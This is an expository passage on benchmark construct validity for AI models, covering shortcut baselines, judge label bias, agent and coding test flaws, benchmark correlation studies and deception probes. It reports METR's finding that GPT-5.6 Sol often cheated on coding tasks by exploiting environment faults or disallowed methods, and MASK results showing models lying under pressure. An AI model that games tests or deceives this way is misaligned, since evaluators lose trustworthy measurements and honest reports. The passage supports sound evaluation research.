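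Removing questions helped on VSI-Bench. The trained model's score without images fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and the gap between its scores with and without images widened more than it did after random deletion. On MMMU, a similar method worked no better than random deletion.

Some visual tests are hard to pass reliably without the images. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 522 tasks three times each with the images and other media removed. The model passed 67 of them at least once but only four on all three attempts, which is the pattern lucky guesses on yes/no questions produce. One task asked whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. The model correctly said no, explaining that the director was too far away, but it could not have known the distance. The wording helped in another task, which asked what had created a "muddy channel" that rescue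 workers were clearing. The model said a flood and made up visual evidence that happened to fit.

### What a high baseline does and does not prove

A high score without the question or image proves that a system can do well on the test without using it. A particular system that had the question or image may still have used it, just as a student who could guess the answer from the options may still read the question and work it out.

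On a sample of 400 questions from the filtered Ukrainian exam, GPT-5.6 scored 95.7% with the question and 52.4% with only the answer options. It was therefore right with the question and wrong without it on at least 43% of the sample, which limits how much of its score guessing from the options can explain. On the other questions, it might have used the question, clues in the options or both, so the gap between the two scores is not an estimate of the model's legal ability.

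Finding out which route a system takes requires changing the test and checking whether its answers change. Replacing the engine with a gas stove was one such change to a single question. Chandak and colleagues describe another case, in which DeepSeek V3 picked the right option on an MMLU-Pro question but gave a wrong answer when it had to write its own. This is better evidence of a shortcut than a high baseline is, but even someone who reads the question carefully finds it easier to recognise a correct answer than to produce one.

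### Labels that surface form can predict

The labelled answers that developers use to validate judges and reward models need the same check. A tester tries to predict the labels from the form of the answers alone, without their meaning. Chen and colleagues, who ran the seven-judge experiment, did this for five public label sets with three kinds of predictor. The first used only the number of words, the second used simple counts such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, and the third used short strings of characters. The table shows how often the best predictor picked the preferred answer in a pair, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

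| Label set | Where the labels come from | Labels predicted |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How each pair was constructed | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How each pair was constructed | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How each pair was constructed | 54.7% |

The 55–67% range that Chen and colleagues report for five sets covers only four, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of individual answers and no paired figure.

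A judge needs to see both answers to use many clues, because those clues are relative. RewardBench's preferred answers include both long and short ones, so the length of a single answer is a poor predictor of its label. The benchmark has a reversed length bias, with the shorter answer correct in 59.7% of pairs, but a judge can exploit this only if it sees both answers. The length control behind that reversal evidently does not hold for every pair, since the preferred answer is longer in the other 40.3%.

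Chen and colleagues suggest judging a label set by the room it leaves between people and a surface predictor:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − the best surface predictor's agreement

If people agreed with MT-Bench's labels 80% of the time, for example, the validation power would be 12.6 points. A judge that agreed 70% of the time would be only 2.6 points ahead of the surface predictor, which can't assess quality. We couldn't tell from that score whether the judge was a fair but imperfect judge of quality or mostly followed the form of the answers. The 32.6% of MT-Bench pairs that the surface predictor gets wrong would be more informative, because a judge that relied on exactly the same clues would get all of them wrong.

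Agreement with a test's labels is almost no evidence of the ability it names when the labels follow directly from how the answers were produced. Chen and colleagues tested a set of 5,078 pairs, built by an overlapping group of authors, in which the preferred answer always came from one generating condition and the rejected answer from another. The two conditions also produced answers of different lengths, and a surface predictor recovered 99.6% of the labels.

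The public sets' figures don't show what share of labels judges get by cheating, for two reasons. First, short strings of characters carry some meaning, so the third predictor had some access to content. Second, the clues seem partly specific to each set. In the two cases where Chen and colleagues could train a predictor on one set and test it on another, its chance-corrected agreement with the labels was 0.157 and 0.109, well below what predictors achieved within most of the sets. A judge that has never trained on a set's labels would probably miss many of that set's clues, although a preference for short answers would still help it on RewardBench.

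RM-Bench comes closest to 50%. Its right and wrong answers both come in a range of styles, so surface form doesn't distinguish them.

### Agents that do nothing

The simplest baseline for an AI agent is to do nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tries this on τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should recognise this and leave the records alone, but the benchmark checks only that the records have not changed. An agent that returns empty responses therefore passes all of these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. Its 38% on the airline set is higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

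GPT-4o did worse than nothing, but it doesn't follow that it had no relevant ability. It presumably tried to help some customers whose requests it should have refused, and the idle agent could not make that mistake. Let p be its pass rate on the possible tasks and q its pass rate on the impossible ones. Then

0.62p + 0.38q = 35%

GPT-4o's overall score could mean that it passed 56% of the possible tasks and none of the impossible ones, or 92% of the impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. These would be very different agents. Reporting p and q separately would distinguish them, and so would requiring the agent to tell the customer why it can't make the change.

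The fault in τ-bench concerns what Zhu and colleagues call task validity, which requires that a system can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. They distinguish this from outcome validity, which requires that the grader pass an attempt if and only if the task has been completed. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. In the most extreme case, an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, without completing any task.

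### Test suites that accept wrong solutions

Outcome validity is a particular problem in coding benchmarks, which usually grade a program by running tests on it. An incorrect program can pass if the tests miss the cases where it fails. In SWE-bench, agents must fix reported problems in real software. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues, who found that agents could pass without a correct fix on 7.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 5.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified, a version whose tests people had checked by hand.

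A test suite is a yes/no measure, and each wrong program it accepts lowers its true negative rate. But the 5.2% is a share of tasks, not of wrong fixes, so it doesn't give that rate directly.

Even a few bad tasks can affect a close ranking. Zhu and colleagues report that weak tests made 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard incorrect, so some systems must have gained more from those tests than others.

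The effect was larger on KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast code for graphics processors. Its tests compared each program's output with that of a correct program on random numbers, but the data always had the same shape and arrangement in memory, so code that worked only for that case could pass. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a collection of these programs and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

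More thorough tests reduce this error, but tests can also reject correct solutions, so adding them does not always make the score more accurate.

### When a model takes the shortcut

A baseline shows only that a shortcut exists. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often used shortcuts while METR was measuring its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The measurement used over 100 coding tasks, the longest of which take a person about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

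GPT-5.6 Sol got credit on some tasks by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. METR counts both as cheating, and detected it more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
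|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How cheating is scored can determine whether a task falls within a model's time horizon. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, with three honest successes, two honest failures and five attempts that involve cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if those attempts are discarded and 80% if they count as successes. The task is beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

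None of the three rules measures ability alone. Counting cheating as success gives credit for shortcuts. Counting it as failure assumes that the model would have failed without cheating, but a model can take a shortcut on a task it is able to complete. Discarding those attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. The remaining attempts may also be unrepresentative if the model cheated more on the tasks it found hard.

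If METR detected all the cheating, the first and last rules give lower and upper limits on the result it would have measured had the model worked honestly. The limits differ by a factor of more than 20, and the upper one is far above the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Any cheating that METR missed would have counted as success under all three rules, so even the lower limit of 11.3 hours could be too high.

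METR did not consider any of the figures robust measurements. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR said the review did not change its conclusions. METR also noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a different time horizon for the same model.

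## Do benchmarks measure the concept in their name or something more general?

A model's score on a test can come from an ability other than the one the test is named after, even if the model takes no shortcuts. A test of social bias, for example, may mostly reward careful reading. Withholding the question will not reveal this, because the model needs the question to read carefully. A better check is to compare how the test ranks models with how other tests rank them. If its rankings match those of reasoning tests more closely than those of other bias tests, the test probably measures reasoning.

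### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske's 1959 paper introduced a table for this comparison, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The evaluator measures at least two constructs, each by at least two methods, and records the correlation between every pair of scores. The invented example below measures reasoning and honesty, each with a multiple-choice test and a test of written answers graded by an LLM judge. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how closely a test's scores agree with those from a repeat of the same test.

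| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Reasoning, judged | Honesty, multiple choice | Honesty, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (.80) | | | |
| Reasoning, judged | .60 | (.80) | | |
| Honesty, multiple choice | .35 | .15 | (.80) | |
| Honesty, judged | .15 | .35 | .60 | (.80) |

The two reasoning tests correlate at .60, as do the two honesty tests, which is evidence of convergent validity. Every correlation between reasoning and honesty is lower, which is evidence of discriminant validity. However, reasoning and honesty correlate at .35 when the tests use the same method and at .15 when they use different methods, so the extra .20 is a method effect.

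These values follow from a simple model. Suppose 60% of the variance in each score comes from the construct, 20% from the method and 20% from random error. Let the two constructs correlate at .25, and let the methods be unrelated to each other and to the constructs. The correlations are then

same construct, different methods: 0.60

different constructs, same method: 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.35

different constructs, different methods: 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15

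Now suppose the method supplies 60% of the variance and the construct only 20%. Each test still has a reliability of .80, but the two reasoning tests correlate at only .20, while a reasoning test and an honesty test in the same format correlate at .65. An evaluator with only the two multiple-choice tests would see that they agreed closely but could not tell whether this was due to the constructs or the format.

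A typical leaderboard is in a worse position because it measures one trait by one method. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes replacing it with a grid, in which the evaluator also paraphrases or translates each question, or has the model adopt a persona. That would expose sensitivity to the prompt, but the evaluator would also have to vary the scoring method to expose its effect.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

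Existing benchmarks rarely come in matched sets, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the matrix to those available. They ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each should measure. Seventeen fell under four capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), and the other 39 under seven safety concepts, including bias, refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal (refusal of harmless requests).

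Desai and colleagues left eight benchmarks out of the main analysis. On four of them, the best models scored hardly better than the typical one. The other four ranked models by whether they produced the expected format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, required a one-word answer, but 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers, such as "west north". Models that followed the instructions were marked wrong on those questions, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

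For the remaining 48, they calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks of the same capability gave similar rankings, while benchmarks of the same safety concept gave much less similar ones, with average correlations 0.29 lower. But except for summarisation, rankings were just as similar between benchmarks of different capabilities as between benchmarks of the same one. The capability benchmarks therefore show convergence without discrimination, so knowing that two of them are both called reasoning tests doesn't help predict how similar their rankings will be.

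A ranking uses only each model's overall score, so Desai and colleagues also examined the answers to individual questions on the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, in its simplest form:

P(model m answers question i correctly) = σ(θ_m − b_i)

Here θ_m is the model's level of some underlying trait and b_i is the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one version with a single θ per model for both benchmarks and another with a separate θ per model for each benchmark. They fitted both versions to 80% of the responses and predicted the rest.

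If the two benchmarks measure the same trait, using a separate θ for each benchmark should not improve the predictions. Improvement is measured as the gain in AUC. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a gain of 0.01 means that the predictions put one more pair in a hundred in the right order.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate traits |
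|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability (reasoning or knowledge) | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept (all except privacy) | 0.032 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Desai and colleagues conclude that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks do not measure distinguishable concepts, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. Knowledge benchmarks have more in common with each other than with reasoning benchmarks, so knowledge is somewhat distinct. Reasoning is less distinct, because reasoning benchmarks differ from each other slightly more than they differ from knowledge benchmarks. This is not surprising, since the reasoning group includes maths word problems, law-school puzzles and filling in missing database entries.

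The confidence intervals around these gains are narrow, mostly ±0.001 or ±0.002. They come from resampling the questions, not the models, so they don't show how much the gains would change with a different set of 53 models. The rankings provide better evidence on that point. Desai and colleagues split the models into those released before and after October 2024, and the main patterns appeared in both halves.

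### A bias test that tracks reasoning

BBQ is a question-answering test of social bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype or may have reasoned badly.

To find out which concept BBQ's accuracy score fits better, Desai and colleagues used what they call a relabelling test:

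relabelling statistic = average |correlation| with the proposed concept − average |correlation| with the current concept

Ignoring the sign of each correlation, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). There was reason to suspect this beforehand, because an earlier analysis by Burnell and colleagues had also grouped BBQ with reasoning.

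The result depends partly on how poorly the bias benchmarks agree with one another. A test can agree more with reasoning benchmarks than with bias benchmarks because it measures reasoning, or because the bias benchmarks don't form a coherent group. Reasoning benchmarks are also hard to tell apart from other capability benchmarks, so "general ability" may be a better description than "reasoning" of what BBQ accuracy tracks.

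Accuracy is a weak measure of bias even without these correlations. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 such questions wrong. In its 20 wrong answers, the first always chooses the stereotyped person, while the second chooses that person ten times and the other person ten times. Both are 80% accurate, but only the first shows a bias. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers more often report accuracy. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias result reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

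Desai and colleagues ran the same test on the part of DecodingTrust that asks a model to predict from a list of attributes whether a person earns more than $50,000, and checks whether the predictions differ by race and gender. The scores correlated more strongly with knowledge than with bias, by 0.14. A model that knows more about real inequality may predict larger gaps between groups and so get a worse fairness score. This result is weaker evidence than the first, because they chose knowledge as the alternative after seeing the high correlation in the same data.

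### Format as a rival to the concept

Several bias benchmarks score race and gender separately, which allows a partial version of Campbell and Fiske's matrix. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, scores from two different tests of gender bias should correlate more strongly than the gender and race scores from a single benchmark. Desai and colleagues found that the scores from a single benchmark correlated more strongly, by 0.72. A correlation can't exceed 1, so different tests of bias against the same group must have correlated at 0.28 or less on average.

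For reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they then asked whether agreement between two benchmarks depended more on a shared concept or a shared format. The formats were multiple choice, short answers matched against a key, and free responses graded by an LLM judge. In a regression that included both shared concept and shared format, format had a coefficient of 0.275 and concept 0.138. When they grouped the formats into just LLM-judged and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared (−0.058).

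The second regression is weak evidence because format and concept nearly coincide in these benchmarks. All but one of the refusal benchmarks use an LLM judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks do. Whether two benchmarks share a judge is therefore almost the same as whether they both test refusal, so the regression can barely separate the two effects. The exception, SG-Bench, tests refusal through both free responses and multiple-choice questions. Its multiple-choice version ranks models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the judged refusal tests. This suggests a method effect, but the evidence comes from a single benchmark. Separating format from concept properly would require more benchmarks that test the same refusals in several formats.

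### The software around the model

When a model has to act over many steps, the test method includes the harness as well as the question format. The harness is the software that passes the model information and carries out its actions, and it affects the result. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

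| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. At every level of reasoning effort, switching to the Provider Adapter raised the score, by 35.9 to 80.5 points. The model scored higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort.

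Whether this difference is irrelevant depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed in it. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. But if deciding what to write down is part of the skill being measured, the Provider Adapter leaves some of that skill untested.

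Comparing scores across harnesses is an error. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had itself published, between Astra's 99.9% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%. Of the apparent 92-point improvement, 37 points came from the change of harness. Sol would have gained from such a change too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripling to retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

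To find out whether the Provider Adapter helps some models more than others, an evaluator would have to run models from several developers in both harnesses, as the matrix pairs every construct with every method.

### Refusal and over-refusal

Desai and colleagues regard the refusal and over-refusal benchmarks as a success. Over-refusal benchmarks exist because a model can do well on refusal benchmarks by refusing too much. With both kinds scored so that higher is better, their average correlation across the 53 models was −0.42. Using separate traits for the two concepts also gave a gain of 0.062, the largest for any pair of concepts.

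Both results could come from a single trait. Call it caution, and suppose a more cautious model refuses more requests of every kind. It will then do better on refusal benchmarks and worse on over-refusal benchmarks:

P(refuses a harmful request) = σ(caution − b_i)

P(answers a harmless request) = σ(−caution − b_j)

The version with a single θ can't fit this pattern, because it requires a model that is good at one benchmark to be good at the other. The version with separate traits can fit it by setting one θ to the model's caution and the other to minus its caution, so it will predict much better even though only one trait exists.

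The remedy is to reverse one set of scores before fitting, so that 1 means the model refused in both sets. Desai and colleagues note that the shared-trait version can't represent an inverse relationship, so they reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour. They don't report doing so for refusal and over-refusal, and the equations in their appendix don't include this step. If they did not reverse these scores, the gain of 0.062 is not evidence of two traits.

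The relabelling test also doesn't show whether OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, measures over-refusal specifically or refusal in general. OR-Bench fitted its own label better than it fitted reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, but Desai and colleagues didn't compare it with refusal, the most likely alternative. That comparison would have been fair, because the test ignores the sign of a correlation.

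In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a method that allows benchmarks to have opposite signs on the same factor. They estimated a separate trait for each of eight safety benchmarks, then looked for common factors behind these estimates across 134 models. Two refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89 with each other and at −0.67 to −0.77 with OR-Bench's harder questions. All three belonged to one factor, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness, with OR-Bench at the opposite end from the other two.

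So caution explains much of the relationship, but probably not all of it. Squaring those negative correlations gives a shared variance of 45% to 59%. Some of the rest is error, and some may be discernment, the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 64% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 80% and answers 88%. They could have the same discernment and differ only in caution. But a model that refuses 95% and answers 88% must have better discernment than both.

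A refusal benchmark measures the model's sensitivity as a detector of harmful requests, and an over-refusal benchmark measures its true negative rate. An evaluator needs both figures even if caution drives most of the differences between models. Averaging them with other scores can hide the trade-off between the two. Five of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used reward refusing harmful requests, and only one penalises over-refusal directly. A model that refused everything could therefore average over 60% across the eight. They warn in a post also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that a single safety score can count one behaviour several times or cancel it out.

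The other two of their three factors, which they named truthfulness and contextual harm, may partly be method effects. The contextual harm factor consists of AdvBench, which contains harmful requests much like HarmBench's, and Health-ORSC, a set of health questions. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, while all four benchmarks in the refusal factor are graded by language models. The factors may reflect what the benchmarks ask, but one would also expect this grouping if the scoring method shaped the results. Grading AdvBench's responses with a language model and repeating the analysis would help separate these two explanations.

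### Safety scores that rise with capability

Earlier work found that safety benchmarks can track general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) correlated models' scores on safety benchmarks with a single capability score. To compute the capability score, they put results from 12 capability benchmarks on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum on which the models differed most. For 26 chat models, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the capability results.

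MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which measure how well a model's answers suit human preferences, correlated strongly with general capability, at 78.7% and 62.1% respectively. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A developer could train a larger model, gain points on such a test and present the gain as progress in safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

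The estimates are rough. With 26 models, a correlation of 62.1% has a 95% interval of about 31% to 81%, even counting related models as independent. The choice of examples also matters. A preference score should rise with competence because people prefer competent answers, so the mistake is treating the score as a measure of safety.

Desai and colleagues found something similar for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour. Benchmarks for these concepts correlated more with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts, though the average difference was only 0.04, ignoring signs. Some of the connection is built into the tests. WMDP, which they class under unsafe behaviour, uses multiple-choice questions to measure hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a model that knows more science will know more of the answers. WMDP scores also depend on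 how often a model refuses to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer, so its score may understate what it knows.

A low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues point out. A benchmark that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero. A high correlation also doesn't show that researchers should subtract capability from every safety score, since the subtraction can remove part of the concept the benchmark is meant to measure.

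### What if a general ability is real?

The capability benchmarks might agree strongly because language models' abilities improve together, rather than because the tests are flawed. A larger model with more training often improves at mathematics, law and reading at once, so two perfectly specific tests of reasoning and knowledge would still rank models similarly. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for this. They suggest that future work remove the main common component from every benchmark's scores and check whether the remaining differences still group by concept.

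How strong the agreement looks also depends on which models the evaluator includes. Let two benchmark scores be g + r and g + k, where g is general ability and r and k are unrelated specific skills, each with a variance of 1. The correlation between the scores is

Var(g) / (Var(g) + 1)

In a sample that runs from tiny models to the largest, g might have a variance of 4, giving a correlation of 0.80. Among a few leading models of similar ability, the variance might be 0.25, giving a correlation of 0.20 on the same tests. Desai and colleagues' open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and this wide range favours a high correlation. Splitting the models by release date did not remove the spread, because each half contained both small and large models. Someone choosing between two leading models may therefore learn more from separate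 reasoning and knowledge scores than the study suggests.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to separate ability from size. If a researcher looks for common factors in benchmark scores without considering size, the largest factor tends to be little more than a proxy for it. A second approach, called observational scaling laws, condenses many benchmark scores into a few capability figures and uses them to predict results on other tasks. Its main figure also ends up following size, and it ignores measurement error. Kearns combines the two approaches in what he calls a structured capabilities model. In simplified form, for each capability,

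capability = a × log(size) + remainder

score = b × capability + error

On results from a public leaderboard of open models, including model size removed the dominant factor and gave a better fit after allowing for complexity. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than observational scaling laws did. These are good reasons to include size, but they do not show that the dominant factor was an artefact. If larger models have more general ability, a factor that follows size also follows ability. The method also requires each model's size, which many commercial developers don't disclose.

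A different objection applies to the safety benchmarks, which agreed only weakly. Some useful scores combine parts that need not go together. Desai and colleagues cite the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up ratings of five signs. A baby can do well on one sign and badly on another, and the total is still informative. Bias might also have separate parts, with one benchmark testing stereotypes and another testing unequal decisions.

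This objection can justify a benchmark but not a broad claim based on it. If two tests of bias rank models differently because they cover different parts of the concept, a good result on one doesn't show that a model is unbiased in general. Researchers can also check whether a single benchmark has separate parts. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) sets out a way to test whether HarmBench scores are better explained by one underlying ability or by separate abilities for its standard, contextual and copyright requests. If the separate abilities correlate almost perfectly, one score is enough.

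### Stating the expected correlations first

A correlation of 0.7 between reasoning and knowledge could count as a failure or a success, depending on what one expected. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should write down the expected relationships before they design a benchmark. A map of these relationships is called a nomological network, an idea the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955. It connects a construct to the tasks that make it up and to other constructs, and shows which of them should be related.

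Freiesleben takes reasoning as an example and draws on a well-established theory of human cognitive abilities. The theory has three levels, with narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. According to the theory, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

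The work has four steps:

1. Define the network.
2. Build a benchmark for each narrow task, and check that its questions represent the task and that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task.
3. Combine the tasks into capability scores, and compare their correlations with the network.
4. Resolve any conflicts by changing the benchmarks or the network.

Because of the general factor, the network predicts that capabilities correlate positively, so the agreement between reasoning and knowledge tests in the comparison of 56 benchmarks is not a fault in itself. But one would also expect reasoning tests to agree more with each other than with knowledge tests, and in that comparison they did not.

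The fourth step is the difficult one because when the data conflict with the network, either could be wrong, and the correlations alone don't show which. Freiesleben thinks researchers should usually suspect the benchmarks first, since methods for validating them are still immature. Changing the network instead is risky, because a researcher who can redraw it after seeing the results can make almost any correlation fit, particularly if the network gives only the sign of each relationship and not its size. Publishing the network in advance, with an expected range for each correlation, would limit this risk.

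Another difficulty is that the theory describes people. Freiesleben defends it as a starting point because readers will interpret a word like "reasoning" in its human sense, but he accepts that the network for language models may differ. Some studies suggest that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which would be surprising in a person.

### Separating honesty from accuracy by design

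Researchers can also design a benchmark to keep two concepts separate, instead of correcting the scores afterwards. A model may say something false because it is lying or because it is mistaken. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many honesty tests measure accuracy, because they only check whether the model's statements are true.

MASK compares a model's statements with its beliefs. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the tester first elicits what the model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Suppose the tester asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

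| Belief | Statement under pressure | Is the belief accurate? | Is the statement honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | Yes | No |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Sydney | Canberra | No | No |

A test that checked only whether the final statement was true would pass the models in the first and last rows. It would fail the model that was honest but mistaken and pass the one that tried to deceive but happened to tell the truth.

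Ren, Agarwal and colleagues tested a range of models on MASK, a large set of human-collected examples for measuring honesty. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Most leading models did well on existing tests of truthfulness, yet often lied on MASK when the prompt pressured them to. We would expect these results if MASK measures something other than capability and the older tests largely measure what a model knows.

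MASK scores could still reflect things other than honesty. One of the benchmark's six categories asks the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and another asks it to produce misinformation. A model that complies may be writing the text it was asked for without presenting it as its own view. If so, more obedient models would appear less honest. Adding a sentence that labels the text as fiction would help test this, because the model would be just as obedient but would no longer be deceiving anyone.

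The method also requires a stable belief to compare with, because a model that is guessing will sometimes contradict itself by chance. One category avoids this problem by giving the model the relevant facts in its instructions, so the tester does not have to elicit a belief.

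## Do detectors that read a model's internal states respond only to their target?

MASK infers a model's beliefs from its answers. Other researchers try to read such properties from the model's activations with a small classifier called a probe.

To build a probe for lying, a researcher collects answers labelled honest or deceptive and records the model's activations for each. If h is the list of activations for one answer, logistic regression finds the weights w and the constant b that best fit the labels in

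P(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b)

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also tests a simpler probe, in which w is the average activation for deceptive answers minus the average for truthful ones. In both probes, w is a direction in activation space, and the score depends on how far an answer's activations lie along it.

High accuracy does not show that this direction represents lying. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), the standard training data for deception probes are instruction pairs, where the same statement appears once after an honest instruction and once after a deceptive one. Suppose the activations encode whether the answer is a lie (L = 1 or 0) and whether the instruction was deceptive (I = 1 or 0), and that L and I are always equal in training. The table compares two possible probes, which flag any answer that scores above 2.

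| Case | Score = L + 3I | Score = 3L + I |
|---|---|---|
| Lie after a deceptive instruction (in training) | 4 | 4 |
| Honest answer after an honest instruction (in training) | 0 | 0 |
| Honest answer after a deceptive instruction | 3, flagged | 1 |
| Lie without a deceptive instruction | 1, missed | 3, flagged |

Both probes make no errors on the training data or on any new data of the same kind. Only the last two cases show that the first probe mostly detects the instruction.

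### Control tasks

A probe can also be accurate because it has memorised the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they invented a control task. They drew one of 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. Grammar does not predict these tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang then define

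selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

This is a narrower idea than the chemists' selectivity, which covers interference of any kind.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorise most of the random tags. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo's activations encode. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Their slightly higher accuracy on the first layer may come from the word being easier to identify there.

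A control task does not reveal whether a probe relies on a feature correlated with its target. In the example above, random labels would match neither the lies nor the instructions, so a probe that relied on the instructions would do badly on the random labels and appear highly selective. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the target property.

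*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task but not for real language, so the two accuracies come from different kinds of task.

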